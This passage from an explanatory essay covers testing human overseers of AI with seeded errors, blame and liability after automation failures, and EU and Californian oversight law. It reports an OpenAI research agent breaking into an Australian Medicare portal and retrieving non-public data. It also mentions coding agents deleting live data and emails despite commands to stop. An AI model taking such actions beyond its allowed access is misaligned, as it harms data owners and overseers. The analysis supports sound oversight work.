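| Margin of error | Seeded errors needed | Reviews needed if 1 in 100 contains a seeded error | Time at 4 minutes per review |
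|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 2,400 | 160 hours |
| 10 points | 96 | 9,600 | 640 hours |
| 5 points | 384 | 38,400 | 2,560 hours |

One full-time reviewer would need about four months to see 96 seeded errors at this rate. A team of eight would need two weeks, but each person would see only 12. The margin of error on each person's catch rate would then be about 28 percentage points, so the test could give a useful estimate for the team but would reveal very little about individual members.

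Planting errors more often would give results faster, but reviewers who keep finding errors may look harder than usual, which would make the test overstate the share they catch in ordinary work. A deployer can check for this by planting errors at two different rates and comparing the share that reviewers catch at each.

When an organisation tests reviewers with seeded errors, the kinds of error matter as much as the number. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed varied greatly between tasks, so the result of a test with only one kind of error could depend largely on which kind was chosen. The best source of errors is the organisation's own past failures. Seeded errors must not take effect if a reviewer approves them, and someone has to remove them from the records afterwards.

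The test should also measure false alarms, so the organisation needs some outputs that it knows are correct, including a few that look odd.

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors and find 30 real ones in the same month. If the real errors are about as hard to spot, there were 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, and the reviewers missed 20. Real errors that nobody thought to imitate are probably harder to find, so 20 is more likely too low than too high.

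Many organisations instead look at how often people override the system, because their logs already record it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was. As with the bail judges and the users who approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, we cannot tell from the rate alone whether the officers overrode the system in the right cases.

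A target for overrides would make oversight worse, because reviewers could meet it most easily by rejecting some correct outputs. A change in the override rate is more informative. If overrides fall by half in a month, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading, and a new round of seeded errors can show which.

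## Who is responsible when oversight fails?

Even an organisation that tests its overseers will sometimes miss a harmful error, and people will then ask who is to blame. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted wrongly, while liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Either can arise without the other. A company may have to compensate a customer for a fault nobody there could have foreseen, and an overseer may deserve blame for ignoring a warning even if no harm followed.

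### When is it fair to blame the overseer?

Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that people deserve blame for something only if they could control it and knew or should have known about it. Someone overseeing an AI system can meet these conditions only with information, the means to act and enough time.

An overseer is responsible for a failure only if they knew that something was wrong or could have found out with reasonable effort. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control-room light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the controls had signalled the valve to close. Similarly, an approval prompt that reads "python3 setup.py" does not show a programmer what the script will do.

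To intervene, an overseer needs the skill to recognise the problem, the authority to act and a control that works. A director at Meta saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop, but she could not stop it from her phone. Advisers in Polish employment offices could override a sorting algorithm on screen, but some managers had banned them from doing so.

Overseers can lack the time to do their job. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database took about nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to notice, understand and stop it. An overseer may also have time to read any one approval prompt but not the hundreds that arrive in a day.

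People can be responsible for their own inability to act. A drunk driver cannot excuse a crash by pointing to slow reactions, and a programmer who turns off permission checks cannot use the lack of a prompt as an excuse. In such cases the person is to blame for the earlier choice, provided that they made it freely and could have foreseen the risk. If a manager set a target that nobody could meet with the checks on, the manager shares the blame.

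Safety investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person in the same position would have made the same mistake, which they call the substitution test. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If a company gave its staff the same job under the same conditions, it could infer little about a person from one wrong approval. People can still be at fault for doing something common, such as speeding. But when nearly everyone fails, replacing the person will not prevent the next failure, and whoever designed the job bears more responsibility.

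### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. The person then shields the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the aircraft stall. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts centred on those mistakes leave out how automation had shaped their task. They had to take over suddenly, in confusing conditions, after the computers had done most of the flying.

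The concept applies only when an overseer's blame exceeds their control, so it does not excuse every overseer. Two fatal car crashes show how hard it can be to compare blame with control.

### The Uber and Tesla crashes

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

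Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB concluded that if Vasquez had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had made inattention more likely by cutting its test crews from two people to one, and more dangerous by disabling Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before hitting her.

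The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the distraction of the driver, Vasquez. It also found that Uber, her employer, had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and lacking measures against complacency. There was therefore some basis for blaming Vasquez, but she was the only one to face criminal charges.

A jury in Florida divided responsibility differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

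Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The jury assigned the rest of the fault to McGee.

The verdict against Tesla was still under appeal in July 2026. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only the $43 million as compensation, that limit would reduce Tesla's total from $243 million to about $172 million.

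The two cases differ too much to prove that courts have moved from blaming drivers to blaming companies. Vasquez faced a criminal prosecution, while the Florida jury heard a civil claim and could divide the fault between a driver and a company. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided its share of the fault. Vasquez was also an employee paid to watch the road, while McGee was a customer. The Florida verdict does show that a jury can hold the driver mostly responsible and still give the company a strong reason to fix what it controls.

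### What the AI Act asks of developers and deployers

EU legislators have tried to divide oversight duties before an accident happens. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns separate duties to developers and deployers of high-risk systems.

Article 14 concerns the developer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable overseers to:

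- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate.

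Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. A developer or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

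The oversight duties in the EU AI Act cover much of what reviewers need before they can fairly be blamed. Article 14 deals with knowledge and working controls, and Article 26 adds skill and authority. Neither mentions time, although a court could read "support" in Article 26 to include it. A deployer that trained its reviewers well but gave them 15 seconds per case would have met only some of the conditions for blaming them fairly.

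None of these oversight duties applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved it shortly before it arrived. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the duties now apply from:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices

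Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the change, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

A developer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2029 that neither article covers. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

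Many deployers will never fall under these articles. The online shop's refund agent, for example, is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The shop would still have to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though the amended Article 4 does not require any particular level.

### When does a person's involvement count?

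Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

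A company might try to escape the EU's limits on fully automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and banks decided on the loans, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's decision drew strongly on it.

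The ruling matters for deployers who rely on the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a deployer could follow Articles 14 and 26 and still be making a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The deployer could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority, but the score might still determine the decision in practice.

California's regulators defined human involvement more precisely in privacy rules approved in September 2025. The person making the decision must know how to interpret and use the system's output, must review it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the rules treat the business as having let the technology replace human judgment. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

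This definition excludes a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading. But it does not require reviewers to catch errors. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues would probably have met all three conditions, and 90% of them still did worse than the algorithm.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made without any human involvement, others require that a person be able to depart from the algorithm's advice, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the policies in the last group defined "meaningful".

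Green's first objection is that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Besides the research on automation bias and harmful overrides, he cites London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations and other measures meant to make oversight meaningful often failed to help people spot errors.

His second objection, which would matter even if oversight worked better, is that a promise of human review can reassure the public about a system that an agency should never have adopted. If something then goes wrong, the agency's leaders and the company that sold the system can blame the reviewer.

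Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but others had decided to buy the system and use it in a city where most residents are Black, despite evidence that such technology was less accurate on Black faces.

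In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. The court should have examined the quality of the score instead of relying on judges' discretion.

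Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. It would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system is, which is how he regards police facial recognition. If not, it would consider how far the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little individual judgment needed | Much individual judgment needed |
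|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely automated | Mostly or entirely human, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely human, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Entirely human |

The agency would also have to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It would publish its case, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case.

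### Replies to Green

Defenders of oversight rules can point out that people sometimes catch errors. Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had made wrong. Green mentions this study but treats it as an exception. Later evidence suggests that success depends on the task, since people and AI together tend to do better than either alone on tasks where people are better than the AI. These findings weaken the claim that oversight almost never works, but they support Green's demand that each arrangement be tested.

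Requiring evidence before an agency uses an algorithm can also do harm. While the agency gathers the evidence, people remain subject to its existing decisions, which may be worse than the algorithm's, as most bail judges' decisions were. Green replies that the agency can improve its decisions in other ways while it waits. An agency may also be unable to measure how well its staff oversee a system until they have worked with it. A trial in which the algorithm's advice does not affect real cases would partly solve this problem.

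Human review also has purposes besides accuracy, such as letting people contest a decision. Green replies that a right to ask for review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to use that right. This is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, but not against offering them.

Article 14 of the final AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, so a person's presence is not enough. Both articles place duties on organisations rather than on the individual overseer, which answers part of the complaint about shifting blame. However, neither expressly requires a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch, which is the evidence Green wants.

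His argument about accountability is harder to answer because it holds even if reviewers rarely fail. Even an excellent reviewer cannot decide whether the agency should have bought the system.

### Why a duty about automation bias is hard to enforce

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The only one it names is automation bias, which appears only in the developer's duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention it.

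Many causes of the bias are outside the developer's control. The developer designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, trains the staff and decides what happens to someone who overrides the system. A hospital could buy well-designed software and then give each doctor twice as many scans as they can read carefully. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers also have to address the causes they control. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet confirmed it.

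A developer might also read the wording as requiring only a notice that people tend to trust AI too much. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But being aware of a bias does not necessarily remove it, and even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan accepted planted errors.

Proving that the bias occurred is harder still. A legal case usually concerns one decision, and one wrong decision cannot show whether the person relied on the machine or would have made the same mistake alone. In the Spanish trial, family doctors made the same mistake as the AI 55.8% of the time when they saw its suggestion and 38.8% when they did not. Even if that difference was real, seeing the suggestion would account for only about 30% of the shared mistakes:

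(55.8 − 38.8) / 55.8 ≈ 0.30

If a court asked whether the suggestion had more likely than not caused a particular wrong diagnosis, the answer would have to be no. Causation is easier to prove when people rarely make the mistake unaided. In Skitka's experiment, students missed an average of 2.44 unannounced events with the automated aid and 0.18 without it. By the same calculation, about 93% of the events missed with the aid are attributable to it. A deployer facing a claim would rarely have such a comparison for its own staff.

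Laux and Ruschemeier consider re-enacting the decisions as an experiment but expect this to cost too much in most cases. They think expert testimony is more practical. An expert could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check the system's logs to see how long they spent on each decision. Approvals two seconds apart would be strong evidence that nobody had read the cases.

The parties may also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose developer considers a result fair if women are selected at 80% or more of the rate for men. Suppose the tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the developer's test, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The employer might reasonably consider the original result fair, and EU discrimination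 law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. If nobody can say which result was correct, it is hard to show that a biased overseer accepted the wrong one.

The duty could also lead developers to overcorrect. To avoid a fine, a developer could design its system to encourage doubt, leading overseers to reject more correct answers. The deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences of those mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this risk because they prefer human errors to letting machines decide.

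One proposal is that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases and binding both developers and deployers. The requirements could then change with the evidence. This would not settle who was at fault in a particular case, and the industry could still influence the standards.

### Noticing and reporting: the Medicare breach

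In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it entered the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency.

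Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
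| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI's first failure was not noticing the breach as it happened. It found the incident later, in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. No overseer can read that many runs, so responsibility for noticing the breach lay with the company, which could have monitored the agent automatically or blocked it from reaching outside websites.

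OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. That would make the harm smaller, but the agency could not check the claim or fix the vulnerability until it knew about the breach.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concluded that the timing and method of disclosure were inadequate. It also faulted the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Services Australia was also partly responsible, since the portal let an outsider run instructions without a password, but that weakness does not excuse the company whose agent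 exploited it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and to create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

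A reporting deadline is useful only if it covers the right systems. The AI Act generally gives developers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. OpenAI took about twice that long, but the rule would probably not have covered an internal research agent even if the breach had happened in Europe. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also doesn't limit how long the incident can go unnoticed, which was 54 days in this case. It could even discourage companies from looking for incidents.

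Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the recommendations Australia is considering include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if its associates pay bribes for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. A similar offence for AI would suit cases where nobody intended the harm, because prosecutors could examine the company's precautions without finding a guilty employee.

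### Who can prevent which failure?

In most of these cases, someone other than the nearest person could have prevented the failure more reliably:

| Failure | Who is best placed to prevent it | What they can do | When the overseer shares the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency adopts a system unfit for the decision | The agency's leaders | Demand evidence before adopting it | Rarely, unless they hid known faults |
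| The prompt or display hides what the system is doing | Developer | Show the action and its likely effects | If they could easily have found out and did not |
| The agent can delete live data or pay out too much | Deployer, using controls the developer provides | Restrict its permissions | If they bypassed the restriction |
| The stop control does not work | Developer builds it, deployer tests it | Provide and test a control that does not depend on the agent | If they had a working control and chose not to use it |
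| Reviewers have too many cases to read | Deployer | Add staff or reduce the number of reviews | If they had time and still did not read |
| Staff fear punishment for overriding the system | The deployer's managers | Protect reasonable overrides and halts | If they ignored a serious danger they could safely have stopped |
| A trained overseer with enough time ignores a clear warning | Overseer | Check the warning and act on it | Yes |
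| Nobody notices or reports a breach | The organisation running the agent | Monitor it automatically and report promptly to the right people | If they knew and kept quiet |
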